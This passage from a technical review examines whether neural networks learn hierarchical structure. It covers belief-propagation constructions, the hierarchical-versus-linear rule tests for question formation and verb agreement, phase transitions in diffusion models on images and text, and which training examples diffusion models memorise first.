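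The control has somewhat wider layers than the other networks, so the comparison is not perfectly even. But the control shows that a network can represent the hidden symbols without the attention pattern thought to compute them. The pattern may help the ordinary networks predict more accurately, or may be only one of several ways they can get the same information.

Allen-Zhu and Li's probes looked for the symbols of the correct tree, which would help any accurate predictor. Dynamic programming also records units that fit the rules locally but don't belong to that tree. Evidence that a network stores these rejected candidates too would point more specifically to dynamic programming.

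### What networks can provably compute

A mathematical construction can show that a network is capable of exact inference. *U-Nets as Belief Propagation* (Mei, 2025) gives one for the U-Net, an architecture common in image generation. A U-Net shrinks an image layer by layer and then enlarges it, while skip connections carry results from each shrinking layer to the enlarging layer of the same size.

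In Mei's construction, the shrinking half performs the upward pass of belief propagation, and the enlarging half performs the downward pass. In the downward pass, the message to a unit must leave out that unit's own evidence, just as the message to the first hidden symbol left out the first pair's evidence in step 3 of the four-token example. Mei's network stores evidence as logarithms, so it can remove the unit's contribution by subtraction, and a skip connection supplies the number to subtract.

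Mei also proves that the number of training examples needed does not grow exponentially with input length. For a convolutional network that classifies data from a regular tree with two possible symbols and at least three children per node, the number grows no faster than about the fourth power of the length, ignoring smaller factors. A similar argument gives a bound for U-Nets that remove noise.

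The theorem does not cover the Random Hierarchy Model, because it assumes that a symbol's children are independent once the symbol is known, and that every child is possible under every parent. In the four-token example, a produces xx or yz, so its first child determines its second. The proof also concerns the network with the lowest training error and does not show that gradient descent finds it. *A Phase Transition in Diffusion Models Reveals the Hierarchical Nature of Data* (2024) notes the same resemblance between U-Nets and belief propagation, but leaves open whether trained U-Nets approximate the algorithm.

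*An expressivity analysis of hierarchical modelling in deep transformers via bounded-depth grammars* gives explicit upper bounds on the size a transformer needs to predict which words may come next. For a grammar with L levels of rules, at most M rules per level, at most B symbols per rule and c possible tree shapes, L ordinary layers are enough if they are followed by 5L + 7 layers that process each position separately, with at most 4cBM² neurons each. In the earlier example grammar with triples and five levels, M is 64, B is 3 and c is 1, which gives five ordinary layers and 32 additional layers of at most 49,152 neurons each.

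This improves on an earlier construction by Zhao and colleagues, in which the number of layers grows with the length of the sentence instead of the depth of the tree. The guarantee is still weaker than exact inference, because the transformer gives almost no probability to impossible words but need not give possible words their correct probabilities.

The construction's dependence on tree shapes is a more serious limitation. It needs separate attention heads for each shape, and six rounds of expansion into pairs or triples can produce about 10⁸⁸ shapes. The theorem also requires all of a symbol's rules to have the same length, a condition that Allen-Zhu and Li's grammars do not meet. Their networks learned those grammars with 86 million parameters, so the networks must use a method that needs far fewer parameters than this construction.

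### Testing whether a network runs the algorithm

Comparing outputs cannot identify an algorithm, because different algorithms can compute the same function. Garnier-Brun and colleagues' single upward pass always gives the same probabilities as ordinary belief propagation, but it stores different intermediate quantities. Probes narrow down the possibilities, but the network may not use the information they recover as the algorithm does.

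A causal test would change a stored hidden symbol and check whether the network's predictions change as the algorithm requires. In the string x?z?, the second hidden symbol could be b or c, and the missing second token is x with probability 2/3. Editing the network's activity to represent the second symbol as c should raise its predicted probability of x to 1, and editing it to represent b should lower that probability to 1/2.

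Neither Garnier-Brun and colleagues nor Allen-Zhu and Li edited hidden states in this way. The filter does show that changing the correlations in the training data changes the attention maps and which hidden symbols probes can recover. This is causal evidence about where the representations come from, but not about how the network uses them. *An expressivity analysis* suggests searching trained networks for circuits, small sets of connections that account for a particular behaviour.

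The networks' failures also help show the limits of their resemblance to exact inference. The original GPT-2 design's divergence from the true distribution grew from 0.00008 on the easiest of Allen-Zhu and Li's five hard grammars to 0.0046 on the hardest. The relative design's divergence grew only from 0.0001 to 0.0004, so part of the failure comes from how the original design represents position. Garnier-Brun and colleagues cite work by Khalighinejad and colleagues in which transformers that had to output the most probable tree could fall short of the exact algorithm when ambiguity was high.

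Errors in the input cause a different kind of failure. When Allen-Zhu and Li randomly replaced about 15% of the tokens in a 50-token opening, networks trained on clean strings completed it grammatically only about 30% of the time. This result provides little evidence about the networks' algorithm, because such an opening usually has zero probability under the clean grammar, and exact inference does not define how to continue it.

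When the training data also contained errors, accuracy rose to 60–82%, depending on the type of error, if the network chose only its most probable tokens. When it sampled tokens in proportion to their probabilities, it continued a flawed opening with further errors. Exact inference would do the same, because an error in the opening means that the string comes from the flawed part of the data.

Networks much smaller than GPT-2's smallest version could not learn the hardest grammar at all, but English syntax was far easier. Allen-Zhu and Li extracted a grammar from the Penn Treebank, a collection of annotated English sentences, leaving out rare rules and replacing words with their grammatical categories. A network with only 135,000 parameters produced strings that followed this grammar about 95% of the time. The average sentence has 28 tokens, and neighbouring categories often indicate which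 phrase they belong to, so a network can learn this part of English with much less of the long-range parsing that the artificial grammars require.

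## Whether networks prefer a hierarchical rule to a linear one

In the experiments on artificial grammars, no simple shortcut was accurate on new strings, so high accuracy showed that a network can learn a hierarchy. Ordinary sentences, however, often fit a rule based on word order as well as they fit one based on phrase structure, and a network trained on them may learn the word-order rule even if it is able to learn the other. To find out which rule a network learns, researchers train it on sentences that fit both and test it on sentences for which the two rules give different answers.

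### Two ways to form a question

The best-known test is turning a statement into a question. "The dog does chase the cats that don't sleep" becomes "Does the dog chase the cats that don't sleep?" Two rules give this answer:

- **Linear:** move the first auxiliary verb in the sentence to the front.
- **Hierarchical:** move the auxiliary verb of the main clause to the front.

The rules disagree when a relative clause with its own auxiliary is part of the subject, as in "The dog that doesn't bark does sleep." The first auxiliary is "doesn't", but the main clause is "the dog does sleep":

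- The linear rule gives "Doesn't the dog that bark does sleep?"
- The hierarchical rule gives "Does the dog that doesn't bark sleep?"

The two rules give answers with different first words, so researchers usually report how often the network's first word is the main clause's auxiliary. A network scores 100% if it always follows the hierarchical rule and 0% if it always follows the linear one.

The test comes from a debate about how children learn grammar. Noam Chomsky argued that children must have an innate bias towards the hierarchical rule, because they all learn it even though they rarely hear questions that rule out the linear one. Linguists call this the argument from the poverty of the stimulus, and some dispute that children rarely hear such questions.

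A second test uses verb agreement. The network has to put "the dog by the cats slept" into the present tense. The hierarchical rule makes the verb agree with its subject ("sleeps"), and the linear rule makes it agree with the nearest noun ("sleep"). In the training sentences, both nouns are singular or both are plural, so the two rules give the same verb.

### Recurrent and tree-structured networks

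McCoy, Frank and Linzen (2020), in *Does syntax need to grow on trees?*, ran both tests on recurrent networks, which read a sentence one word at a time and update a running summary. They compared several designs, including the GRU and the LSTM, with and without attention. They also built a network that combines words in the order set by a parse tree they supplied. The table shows median scores over 100 random starting points.

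| Network | Questions | Tense |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM, no attention | 2% | 4% |
| GRU, no attention | 1% | 4% |
| GRU, attention by location | 78% | 0% |
| GRU, no attention, with brackets marking the parse | 35% | 0% |
| Tree-structured, correct trees | 99% | 94% |
| Tree-structured, trees that always branch to the right | 5% | 7% |

The GRU with attention followed the hierarchical rule for questions but not for tense, so it had no general preference for hierarchy. Only the tree-structured network with correct trees followed the hierarchical rule on both tasks. Neither parse information nor a tree-structured architecture was enough on its own.

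McCoy and colleagues then trained networks on data that fit only one of the two rules. The GRU without attention, which had scored 1% on questions, produced the right auxiliary every time, whichever rule the data required. On the tense task, it produced the right verb form 91% of the time under either rule. It could therefore learn the hierarchical rule, but had learned the linear one when the data allowed both. A test of accuracy on unambiguous data would not have revealed this preference.

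### Hierarchical behaviour that appears late

Early studies found that transformers also followed the linear rule. *Grokking of Hierarchical Structure in Vanilla Transformers* (Murty, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) showed that some of these studies had stopped training too soon. Researchers usually stop training when accuracy on sentences like those in the training set no longer improves. At that point, the paper's transformers averaged below 40% on questions and below 50% on tense. After 300,000 training steps, the averages had risen to almost 90% and almost 80%.

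They called this structural grokking, after "grokking", in which a network begins to handle new examples long after it has fitted its training data. Structural grokking was most common in networks of intermediate depth. Among networks with two to ten layers, the shallowest and deepest rarely reached 80%.

Murty and colleagues also measured how closely a tree-structured computation could approximate each network's processing. The approximation was closest for networks of the depths that generalised best. But the best-fitting trees came to resemble the correct parses in all the networks, including those that failed the test. Recovering a parse tree from a network's activity therefore does not show that its output will follow the hierarchical rule.

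### The effect of the training objective

*Learning Syntax Without Planting Trees* (Ahuja, Balachandran and colleagues, 2024) found another reason for the conflicting results. Some studies had trained networks to predict every word of the statement and the question (language modelling), while others had trained them to predict only the question. The paper compared five training objectives on up to five tasks, with five random seeds each. A seed fixes a network's starting parameters and the order of its training examples.

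Of the five training objectives, only language modelling led to high scores on every task. It averaged about 75% on English questions, and some seeds reached 100%. The other four were predicting only the question with a separate encoder and decoder, predicting only the question with a single transformer, choosing the auxiliary from a list, and filling in missing auxiliaries. Using 12 layers in the single transformer raised its average on English questions to 60%, the highest for any setting of these four objectives.

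The training objective also affects which rule recurrent networks learn. Ahuja and colleagues trained a GRU without attention as a language model, and it learned the hierarchical rule for questions. This weakens McCoy and colleagues' suggestion that hierarchical generalisation may require a tree structure built into the network, because they trained their recurrent networks to predict only the output sentence.

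A high score does not always show that a network has learned the hierarchical rule. The encoder-decoder transformer did nearly as well as the language model on tense, but the subject of the main verb in that dataset is always the first noun, so the network could succeed by making the verb agree with that noun. Ahuja and colleagues suspect that it did, because its processing was much less tree-like and a probe could not reliably recover word categories from its last layer.

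They also found that one transformer can contain both rules. They removed attention heads from a partly trained network that scored 30% on questions. Removing one set of heads left a smaller network that scored 100%, and removing another left one that scored 0% but still answered ordinary questions correctly. They could find both smaller networks for most of training. When they added 10,000 examples that fit only the hierarchical rule to the original 100,000, they could no longer find a network that followed the linear rule. The same procedure failed on untrained networks, so removing heads does not by itself create the rules.

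### Whether the hierarchical rule is simpler

Moving the first auxiliary looks simpler than finding the main clause. But a language model has to predict whole sentences, and Ahuja and colleagues argue that a hierarchical grammar may be the simplest description of those. They use Bayes' rule to compare grammars G for the data D:

P(G | D) ∝ P(D | G) · P(G).

The first factor on the right measures how well the grammar fits the data. The second, the prior, is higher for simpler grammars. In the main calculation, each extra hidden symbol or rule at least halves the prior.

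The comparison uses a simpler agreement task, in which the network continues "the dog by the cats" with a verb. The grammars generate sentence types, which are sequences of word categories such as "determiner, singular noun, verb". The verb agrees with its subject in a context-free grammar and with the nearest noun in a regular grammar, which generates a sentence from left to right one word at a time.

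Ahuja and colleagues built a small and a large version of each grammar. Each small grammar generates 18 sentence types, of which 12 fit both rules and 6 fit only one. Each large grammar generates 180 types, of which 120 fit both. The researchers trained transformers only on the types that fit both rules, filling in words to make 50,000 sentences for each version.

They also scored two extreme grammars. The one-state grammar lets any word category follow any other, and the flat grammar lists the sentence types. The table gives the logarithm of P(D | G) · P(G), where scores closer to zero are better.

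| Grammar | 12 shared types | 120 shared types |
|---|---|---|
| Context-free (hierarchical rule) | −203 | −1,006 |
| Regular (linear rule) | −220 | −1,235 |
| One-state | −172 | −2,355 |
| Flat | −311 | −5,141 |

With 120 types, the context-free grammar has the best score. The regular grammar fits the data slightly better, by 23 on this scale, but its prior is worse by 252. The regular grammar cannot define a noun phrase once and reuse it before and after the verb, so it needs 63 rules where the context-free grammar needs 38. Transformers trained on these types chose the hierarchically correct main verb almost every time. They also got every verb in a sentence right much more often than a rule of agreeing with the first noun, which does so in only 33% of sentences.

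With 12 types, the one-state grammar, which follows neither agreement rule, has the best score. The transformers also showed no preference between the rules, choosing the hierarchically correct verb about half the time.

The explanation predicts that networks will prefer the linear rule when the regular grammar with nearest-noun agreement scores best. That grammar did not score best in either case, so the experiments did not test this prediction. Networks should be most likely to prefer the linear rule when sentences are so uniform that a context-free grammar has little to reuse, but even with 12 types the context-free grammar scored better than the regular one.

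The evidence is a correlation across two datasets, and Ahuja and colleagues do not claim that transformers compare grammars internally. Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis (2024), in *Sometimes I am a Tree*, object that the explanation does not account for the delay in learning the hierarchical rule or the differences between seeds. The second objection is hard to answer because the scores depend only on the data and the prior, so they are the same for every seed.

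### Training data, random seeds and model size

Qin and colleagues attribute the outcome mainly to the data. In half of the training examples for the standard question test, the network must copy a statement unchanged. The questions must fit both rules, but the copied statements can include centre embedding, where a clause separates the subject from its verb, as in "The dog that doesn't bark does sleep". In right-branching sentences, any extra clause comes at the end.

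The researchers trained transformers from 50 seeds on each of several data mixtures. Without centre-embedded statements, no seed learned the hierarchical rule. When all the copied statements were centre-embedded, the networks strongly favoured it. Word order is a poor guide to which verb belongs to which subject in a centre-embedded statement, so representing phrases helps a network predict the words. The copied statements therefore influence which rule a network learns, even though the training questions fit both rules.

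Small changes to the mixture had large effects. Adding 1% of right-branching statements to an otherwise centre-embedded set made the networks much less likely to learn the hierarchical rule. With 99% right-branching and 1% centre-embedded statements, they consistently followed the linear rule. With only right-branching statements, they scored about 25%, which is chance for four possible auxiliaries, so they had learned neither rule.

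The variety of sentences mattered too. Qin and colleagues varied the number of different syntax trees among the centre-embedded statements:

- With fewer than five trees, the networks applied the hierarchical rule only to sentence structures like those they had seen.
- With 5 to 20, test accuracy swung up and down during training and differed between seeds.
- With 50 or more, the networks reliably adopted the hierarchical rule.

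In the experiments that mixed the two kinds of statement, every run whose test accuracy stabilized ended at either 0% or 100%. Qin and colleagues attribute structural grokking to competition between the two kinds. When only one kind was present, they found no gradual switch from one rule to the other.

In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) repeated the question test with 80 seeds per setting. When 10% of the rule-inducing sentences favoured the hierarchical rule, some seeds scored 0% and others 80–100%. Raising that share made the hierarchical rule more likely, but even at 100% some seeds learned the linear one.

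In this experiment, larger networks applied a rule more consistently, but the seed still affected which rule they applied. With 90% hierarchical sentences, most three-layer transformers scored around 70%, so they applied neither rule consistently. Most six-layer transformers scored 100%, and some scored 0%. An average of 70% can therefore come from networks that all behave inconsistently or from a mixture of networks that each follow one rule, which makes averages over five or ten seeds, such as those in the earlier transformer studies, hard to interpret.

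### Adding a stack

Architecture can still affect which rule a network prefers. In *Bearing Syntactic Fruit with Stack-Augmented Neural Networks*, DuSell and Cotterell (2025) gave transformers a stack, a memory that returns the most recently stored item first. Parsers use stacks to track unfinished phrases. In the most successful version, the stack can follow many possible parses at once, and the network learns to use it without training on parse trees.

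On English questions, this network gave the whole hierarchical answer an average probability of 32%. Networks in earlier work typically produced no completely correct answers, even when the first word was right. A stack helps, but it does not produce a preference for hierarchy on every task. In a tense task that used forms of "do", every transformer tested, with or without a stack, preferred the linear rule. On German questions and on turning active sentences into passive ones, even the transformer without a stack preferred the hierarchical rule.

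### Tests with natural text

Large language models apply the hierarchical rule to English questions. *Grammaticality Judgments in Humans and Language Models* (2025) reports that GPT-4, an older OpenAI model, judged such questions with 100% accuracy in English and Norwegian. This shows that GPT-4 could use the hierarchical rule, but not that it would have learned that rule over the linear one from data that fit both, because its training text presumably contained many sentences that fit only the hierarchical rule.

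Controlled training sets give weaker results. According to *A Unified Assessment of the Poverty of the Stimulus Argument* (2026), transformers trained on about 10 million words learn something about several such rules without direct evidence for them. But they level off at about 75% on the rules for what a pronoun can refer to, even with 100 million words, while children reach 90% by age six.

In *Once a Tree, Always a Tree?*, Yamaguchi, Taniguchi and colleagues (2026) filtered Wikipedia to remove the evidence that distinguishes the hierarchical rule from the linear one. They removed sentences in which another noun comes between the subject and its verb, and sentences with deeply nested clauses. A small GPT-2 model trained only on the remaining English text scored 56% on a test of verb agreement, where chance is 50%. The ambiguous text was therefore not enough for the model to learn the hierarchical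 rule reliably.

They then tested whether evidence from one language helps with another. The models first trained on text in which half the sentences came from a set containing such evidence, then on English without it. Their scores on the main test were higher than those of models that never received the evidence, by 5.5 percentage points when the first language was English, 1.7 for German, 1.0 for Russian and 0.5 for Japanese.

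The gain depended on shared vocabulary. When the researchers gave every English word fragment a new code for the second stage, so that the model had to learn a new vocabulary for the same language, the gain fell from 5.5 points to 0.8. Keeping 1,000 of the old codes restored it. In this experiment, then, what the models had learned about hierarchy was largely tied to particular words. But the models were small, and most of their parameters stayed fixed during the second stage, so larger models with ordinary training might transfer more.

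## Diffusion models as a test for hidden levels in images and text

Tests of hierarchical rules use sentences whose structure linguists already know, but the parts of photographs and ordinary prose aren't labeled. Diffusion models, which generate data by removing noise, offer an indirect way to look for hidden levels. Researchers partly corrupt a real image or text, have the model restore it, and examine which features it recovers and which change together.

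### Adding noise and removing it

To train a diffusion model on images, engineers mix each training image x₀ with random noise η:

x_t = √α_t · x₀ + √(1 − α_t) · η.

The number α_t falls from 1 at time 0 to almost 0 at the final time T, when only noise remains. A network learns to estimate the original image from the noisy one. To generate a new image, the model starts from pure noise and removes a little at a time, using the network's estimate at each step. Diffusion models for text often mask tokens instead of adding noise. At time t, the process hides a fraction t/T of the tokens, and the network learns to fill them in.

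A forward-backward experiment adds noise to a real image up to a chosen time t, then uses the model to denoise it into a clean image. If t is small, the final image is nearly the same as the original. If t is the maximum time T, the two are unrelated. At intermediate times, the model fills in whatever the noise has destroyed. Denoising involves chance, so repeated runs from the same image give different results.

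*A Phase Transition in Diffusion Models Reveals the Hierarchical Nature of Data* gives examples in which small features of an image survive enough noise to change the identity of the object. A leopard becomes a wolf with similar eyes, nose and ears, and a car becomes a sofa whose armrests have the shape of the headlights. These examples contradict the intuition that only the broad layout survives at high noise.

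### Why a tree loses its class abruptly

The paper derives this behaviour for the Random Hierarchy Model, where belief propagation gives the best possible denoising. In a simplified version of the noise, the evidence for each token gives the correct symbol a probability of p = 1 − ε + ε/v and divides the rest equally among the other symbols. The noise level ε runs from 0 to 1. Averaged over random grammars, the probability that the evidence then gives to the correct parent is

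F(p) = [p^s + f · (m − 1)/(mv − 1) · (1 − p^s)] / [p^s + f(1 − p^s)].

The term p^s is the probability that all s children are correct. The remaining 1 − p^s is the probability of wrong strings, but the grammar allows only a fraction f of these, and belief propagation rules out the others. The small extra term in the numerator covers wrong strings that are synonyms of the right one. Each further application of F gives the probability one level higher, up to the class.

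An error in any of its s children can make a parent wrong, but most wrong strings are ungrammatical, so they can be detected. If each child has a small probability δ of being wrong, the parent's probability of being wrong is about sfδ. When sf is above 1, even slight noise grows on the way up and the class is lost. When sf is below 1, noise below a critical level shrinks on the way up, while noise above that level still grows.

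The table applies F to a ten-level grammar with 32 symbols per level and eight rules per symbol, each producing a pair of symbols (s = 2), so sf is about 0.5. The columns show the probability of the correct symbol, using only evidence from the levels below, at noise levels on either side of the critical value of about 0.73.

| Level | Noise 0.67 | Noise 0.77 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (tokens) | 35% | 25% |
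| 2 | 42% | 21% |
| 4 | 55% | 14% |
| 6 | 74% | 7% |
| 8 | 91% | 3% |
| 10 (class) | 97% | 3% |

A modest increase in noise lowers the probability of the class from near certainty to the 3% expected by chance. The tokens lose only some of their evidence, because F has not yet acted on them. Above the critical noise level, a denoised string therefore usually belongs to a new class but keeps some of the old tokens and low-level symbols. Below it, the class is the most stable feature. Curves showing how well high and low levels survive as noise increases should cross near the transition.

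Exact belief propagation on strings of 1,024 tokens confirmed the drop and the crossing. The drop becomes discontinuous only in an infinitely deep tree.

### The test on ImageNet

For photographs, the researchers used a diffusion model that generates ImageNet pictures at 256 × 256 pixels without being told a class. To measure features at different levels, they used the layers of ConvNeXt, a convolutional image classifier. For 10,000 images, ten from each class, they compared each layer's activity on the original with its activity on the regenerated image.

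Early layers changed first, and gradually. The similarity of the final outputs, which represent the class, stayed high and then dropped sharply near t = T/2. The curves crossed around that point, and beyond it the early layers were the most similar. Three versions of the ResNet classifier showed the same pattern, as did a seven-layer convolutional network trained on the Random Hierarchy Model, where the levels are known.

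The drop alone is weak evidence for a tree, because any data with distinct classes can produce one. *Dynamical Regimes of Discrete Diffusion Models* (2026) derives such a transition for two-class data made of binary variables, with no hierarchy. The crossing is a more specific prediction, which the ImageNet researchers tested by repeating the experiment on points from two well-separated Gaussian clouds in 1,024 dimensions, with a fully connected network as the classifier. The class similarity again dropped near 0.6T, but the similarity in the hidden layers followed the same curve, so there was no crossing.

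This control shows that classes alone do not produce a crossing. But the clouds have no local features that could survive a change of class, so the control does not distinguish a tree of parts from other kinds of multi-scale structure. In photographs, noise erases fine detail first and leaves broad areas of colour. Early layers respond to colour as well as edges, so some of their similarity at high noise could come from the surviving colours rather than from reused eyes or ears.

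### Blocks that change together

Sclocchi and colleagues derived a different prediction, about which tokens change at the same time. If denoising replaces a hidden symbol, many of the tokens below it should change together. They give each position i the value σᵢ = +1 if its token changed and −1 if it did not, and measure over repeated runs from the same original

C_ij = ⟨σᵢσⱼ⟩ − ⟨σᵢ⟩⟨σⱼ⟩.

They average C over originals, then divide its sum over all pairs of positions by the sum of the terms with i = j. The result is the dynamical susceptibility χ, a quantity from the physics of glasses. It is roughly the number of tokens in a block that changes together. For example, χ is 1 if tokens change independently, and 4 if a string consists of blocks of four tokens that always change together while separate blocks change independently.

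In the Random Hierarchy Model, blocks should be largest at the class transition. With little noise, only low-level symbols change, and each affects few tokens. With a lot of noise, almost everything changes in every run, so there is little shared variation left to measure. Near the critical noise ε*, the outcome is uncertain at every level. The probability p starts close to the value p* that F leaves unchanged, and its distance from p* grows at each level by a constant factor F′(p*), a little under 1.5 in the grammar above. If it takes ℓ levels for p to settle near certainty or chance, changes are correlated over about s^ℓ tokens. This gives a correlation length of

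ξ ∼ |ε − ε*|^(−ν), with ν = ln s / ln F′(p*).

In this grammar, halving the distance to the critical noise more than triples the correlation length.

Simulations with 512-token strings, using 256 originals and 256 runs from each, matched the formula and showed a peak in χ at ε ≈ 0.74. With masking, the peak came when only about 30% of the tokens were hidden. The calculation ignores random differences in evidence between tokens, which are large when some tokens are fully visible and others are hidden. The peak's position therefore depends on the kind of noise as well as the grammar, and the only general prediction is that a peak occurs at an intermediate noise level.

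### Peaks in text and photographs

For text, Sclocchi and colleagues applied a masked diffusion model to 300 passages of 128 tokens from WikiText2, a collection of Wikipedia articles, with 50 runs at each masking fraction. The correlation length and the susceptibility both peaked at about 0.6T, where the correlation length reached seven or eight tokens.

One of their examples is a passage about a battle in the Korean War. With 10% of its tokens masked and regenerated, "food" became "tanks". With half masked, whole phrases changed, but the passage still described the battle. With 90% masked, the new passage was about an archaeological site. These examples suggest that the subject changes at high noise, but the passages have no class labels to show whether it changes exactly at the peak.

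A correlation length of seven or eight tokens is about the length of a phrase. In the simulated grammar, correlations at the transition extended across the whole string, while in the text they covered only a small part of each passage. Sclocchi and colleagues summed the correlations only up to a distance of ten tokens, to limit distortions from masking a fixed share of a short passage. The experiment therefore provides evidence of phrase-sized blocks, but little evidence about larger units such as paragraphs.

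For photographs, they divided each image into a 7 × 7 grid and described each patch with CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions. They replaced σᵢ with the size of the change in a patch's description. With 344 images and 128 runs from each, χ peaked between 0.6T and 0.7T. In a separate measurement on 10,000 images, the class similarity dropped at about 0.6T. This agreement supports the prediction that the largest blocks appear as the class changes.

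### A control without a tree

Photographs and text have correlations at many scales, and these correlations might produce a peak without any hierarchy. To check this, Sclocchi and colleagues studied a Gaussian random field, a random texture fully described by the correlations between pairs of points. The field is a sum of independent waves, and the variance of a wave with spatial frequency k falls as k^(−a), so the field's correlations follow a power law.

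Noise affects each wave separately. Denoising recovers a wave if its variance exceeds the noise, which holds for frequencies below about

k* = (1/α_t − 1)^(−1/a).

The model must generate all the finer waves anew, so the regenerated texture differs from the original only in details smaller than about 1/k*. As noise increases, k* falls and the changes spread over larger distances, up to the final time T. Both the correlation length and the susceptibility are greatest at T, with no earlier peak.

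This rules out the simplest alternative, that pairwise correlations at many scales are enough. But a Gaussian field also lacks objects, edges and discrete choices, so a stronger control would include some of these and still have no tree.

A flat list of alternatives can produce a peak. Suppose every text copies one of a million unrelated 100-token templates with a vocabulary of 1,000 words, and each copied token has a 5% chance of being a random typo.

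- With half the tokens masked, the visible ones identify the template. Only typos change, independently of one another, and χ is close to 1.
- With only two tokens visible, about one other template fits as well as the true one. In some runs nearly all the tokens return and in others nearly all change, so χ is in the dozens.
- With every token masked, the model almost always picks a different template. Nearly every token changes in every run, and χ is again close to 1.

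With more templates, the peak moves to a lower masking fraction. A text made of short, unrelated phrases, each drawn from its own list, would have phrase-sized blocks like those in WikiText2. The peak is therefore good evidence for hidden choices that each determine several tokens, but a single level of such choices could produce it. The gradual growth of the correlation length before the peak fits several nested levels better, although phrases of different lengths might produce it too. A stricter test would check whether the small blocks that change at low noise lie inside the larger blocks that change at higher noise.

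### Other explanations from physics

Another explanation is based on locality and symmetry. *How Out-of-Equilibrium Phase Transitions can Seed Pattern Formation in Trained Diffusion Models* (Ambrogioni, 2026) studies a dataset of two images, one with every pixel at +1 and the other with every pixel at −1. The denoiser applies the same rule at every pixel, using only a small patch around it. At high noise, it pulls every pixel towards zero. Below a critical noise level, a uniform grey image becomes unstable, and broad waves of light and dark grow fastest because neighbouring patches reinforce one another. With 3 × 3 pixel patches, the instability begins when noise makes up about 94% of the variance.

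Long-range correlations thus appear abruptly even in data with no parts. Ambrogioni found similar signs of this in networks trained on small pictures of clothing and in a large ImageNet model. Steering the ImageNet model towards a requested class also worked better at the critical stage than at random times. These correlations arise while a model generates one image from noise, whereas χ concerns the differences between an original and its regenerated copies, so the theory does not directly reproduce the peak. It does show that a critical point with growing correlations can also occur without a tree structure.

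Two related papers define transitions without assuming that the data has a tree structure. They use the Markov length, the distance beyond which the rest of an image adds almost no information about a pixel once its surroundings are known. *Local Diffusion Models and Phases of Data Distributions* (2025) finds that this length diverges within a narrow range of noise levels, where denoisers that see only small patches fail. *Concurrence of Symmetry Breaking and Nonlocality Phase Transitions in Diffusion Models* (2026) experimentally links this range to the time at which models settle large-scale features.

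The test may also detect the wrong kind of hierarchy, one that relates samples to each other rather than parts within a sample. *Generative diffusion in long-range correlated landscapes* (2026) analyses a model that has a cascade of transitions but only this structure between samples. A diffusion model might similarly settle on an animal, then a dog, then a breed, which would reflect a taxonomy.

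### The encoder as a measuring instrument

The photograph experiments also depend on trained encoders. *A Phase Transition in Diffusion Models Reveals the Hierarchical Nature of Data* describes ConvNeXt's layers as a proxy for the levels of an image. This is partly circular, because the experiment is meant to test for a hierarchy but assumes that the layers already reflect one. ConvNeXt learned to separate the ImageNet classes, so its last layer must change when the class does. Its architecture limits the early layers to small patches. The crossing shows that local features and the class survive different amounts of noise, but it does not identify the intermediate parts that would connect them.

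CLIP could also account for some of the correlation between patches, because its attention layers mix information from the whole image into the description of every patch. A new head on an animal, for example, may alter the description of its unchanged legs. The Gaussian control does not address this, because the researchers compared those fields directly, without CLIP. Sending artificial images with no tree structure, such as dead-leaves images, through the same diffusion and encoding steps would show how large the effect is.

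The text experiment avoids this problem because it compares the tokens themselves. A smaller distortion remains, since some words consist of several tokens that tend to change together. The paper reporting the ImageNet test suggests replacing the classifier's layers with methods that divide an image into nested segments, which would bring the measured units closer to actual parts.

### Coherence over longer distances during training

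The forward-backward experiments use fully trained models, while Favero and colleagues studied how models learn during training. In their theory, described earlier, learning the higher levels of the Random Hierarchy Model requires more examples. A diffusion model trained on too few examples should therefore produce strings that follow the low-level rules but break the higher-level ones.

They tested this with a U-Net on grammars whose rules they could check. With intermediate training sets, the generated strings were correct locally but not as a whole, and correlations between tokens extended over longer distances as the training set grew. The downsampling half of the U-Net became insensitive to synonyms at successively higher levels. The upsampling half regained that sensitivity layer by layer, which it needs to output specific tokens.

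For real text, Favero and colleagues trained a model with 165 million parameters on one pass through OpenWebText, about 10 billion tokens of web pages. Until the model had seen about 70 million tokens, its output had no measurable correlations between tokens. After a billion tokens, its text was coherent over short stretches, and after 10 billion, the text stayed on one subject for longer. They then used the language model Llama 2 to predict each generated token from more and more of the preceding text. Beyond a certain length, extra context stopped improving the predictions, and this length was greater for text generated later in training.

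Researchers trained a diffusion model on ImageNet at 64 × 64 pixels and used the layers of a ResNet to compare its output with real photographs. During training, the statistics of the generated images matched those of the photographs first in the early layers and later in the deeper ones. Samples from early in training contained textures, later ones contained object-like fragments, and the last ones contained whole scenes.

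These observations agree with the theory, but other explanations fit them too. Correlations in text weaken with distance, so any learner that must estimate them from data will find the short-range ones first, whether or not a tree produced them. In the text experiment, the model saw more data only by training for longer, so the effects of data and training time cannot be separated. The more specific prediction, that each level has its own threshold, was tested only on the artificial grammar.

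*Do Diffusion Models Learn to Generalize Basic Visual Skills?* (2026) trained models on pictures that combined four shapes with eight colours, leaving out some combinations. Training on more combinations helped the models produce the missing ones more than training on more pictures of the same combinations did.

### Which examples a model memorises

A diffusion model trained for too long on a fixed dataset begins to copy it, because reproducing the training examples exactly gives the lowest possible training loss. Aparicio Rodriguez, Borovykh and colleagues (2026), in *Diffusion Models Preferentially Memorize Prototypical Examples*, used the Random Hierarchy Model to find out which examples a diffusion model copies first. It might copy unusual examples first because they contribute most to the remaining error, or common ones because it has trained on their parts more often.

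The grammar had four levels, with six symbols per level and four rules per symbol, each replacing the symbol with a pair of symbols. It can produce 6.4 billion strings, of which 20,000 were used for training. At one level, some rules were much more common than others, which made some strings more typical. The networks first learned to generate new grammatical strings and only later began to copy strings from the training set. On average, they copied the typical strings first, although every string occurred just once in the training set. Removing duplicates from a dataset therefore does not protect all examples equally from being copied.

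Copying began with parts. A generated half-string may match the training set by chance, so the researchers estimated the excess. If the training set covers a fraction c of the valid half-strings for a given rule, and N_c of N generated ones match it, the copied share is

λ = (N_c − cN) / [N(1 − c)].

With 30% coverage, we would expect 300 matches in 1,000 by chance. If there are 440, λ is 0.2. This measure rose before the networks produced any complete copies, and rose first for the common rules.

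At this stage the networks also overused common rules and underused rare ones, which Aparicio Rodriguez and colleagues compare to the blandness people call "slop". Stopping training when the error on new data starts to rise usually avoids this, but the margin can be small. Smaller networks copied fewer complete strings but stayed in the bland phase longer.

Copying began later when the uneven rules were at the root than when they were near the tokens. One likely reason is that rules just above the tokens are applied eight times in every string and a root rule only once, so the network sees fewer examples of rare choices at the root. Uneven rules at the root also removed the preference for typical strings. Aparicio Rodriguez and colleagues suggest this happened because a network trained without labels has no signal from which to learn the root, but they leave the question open.

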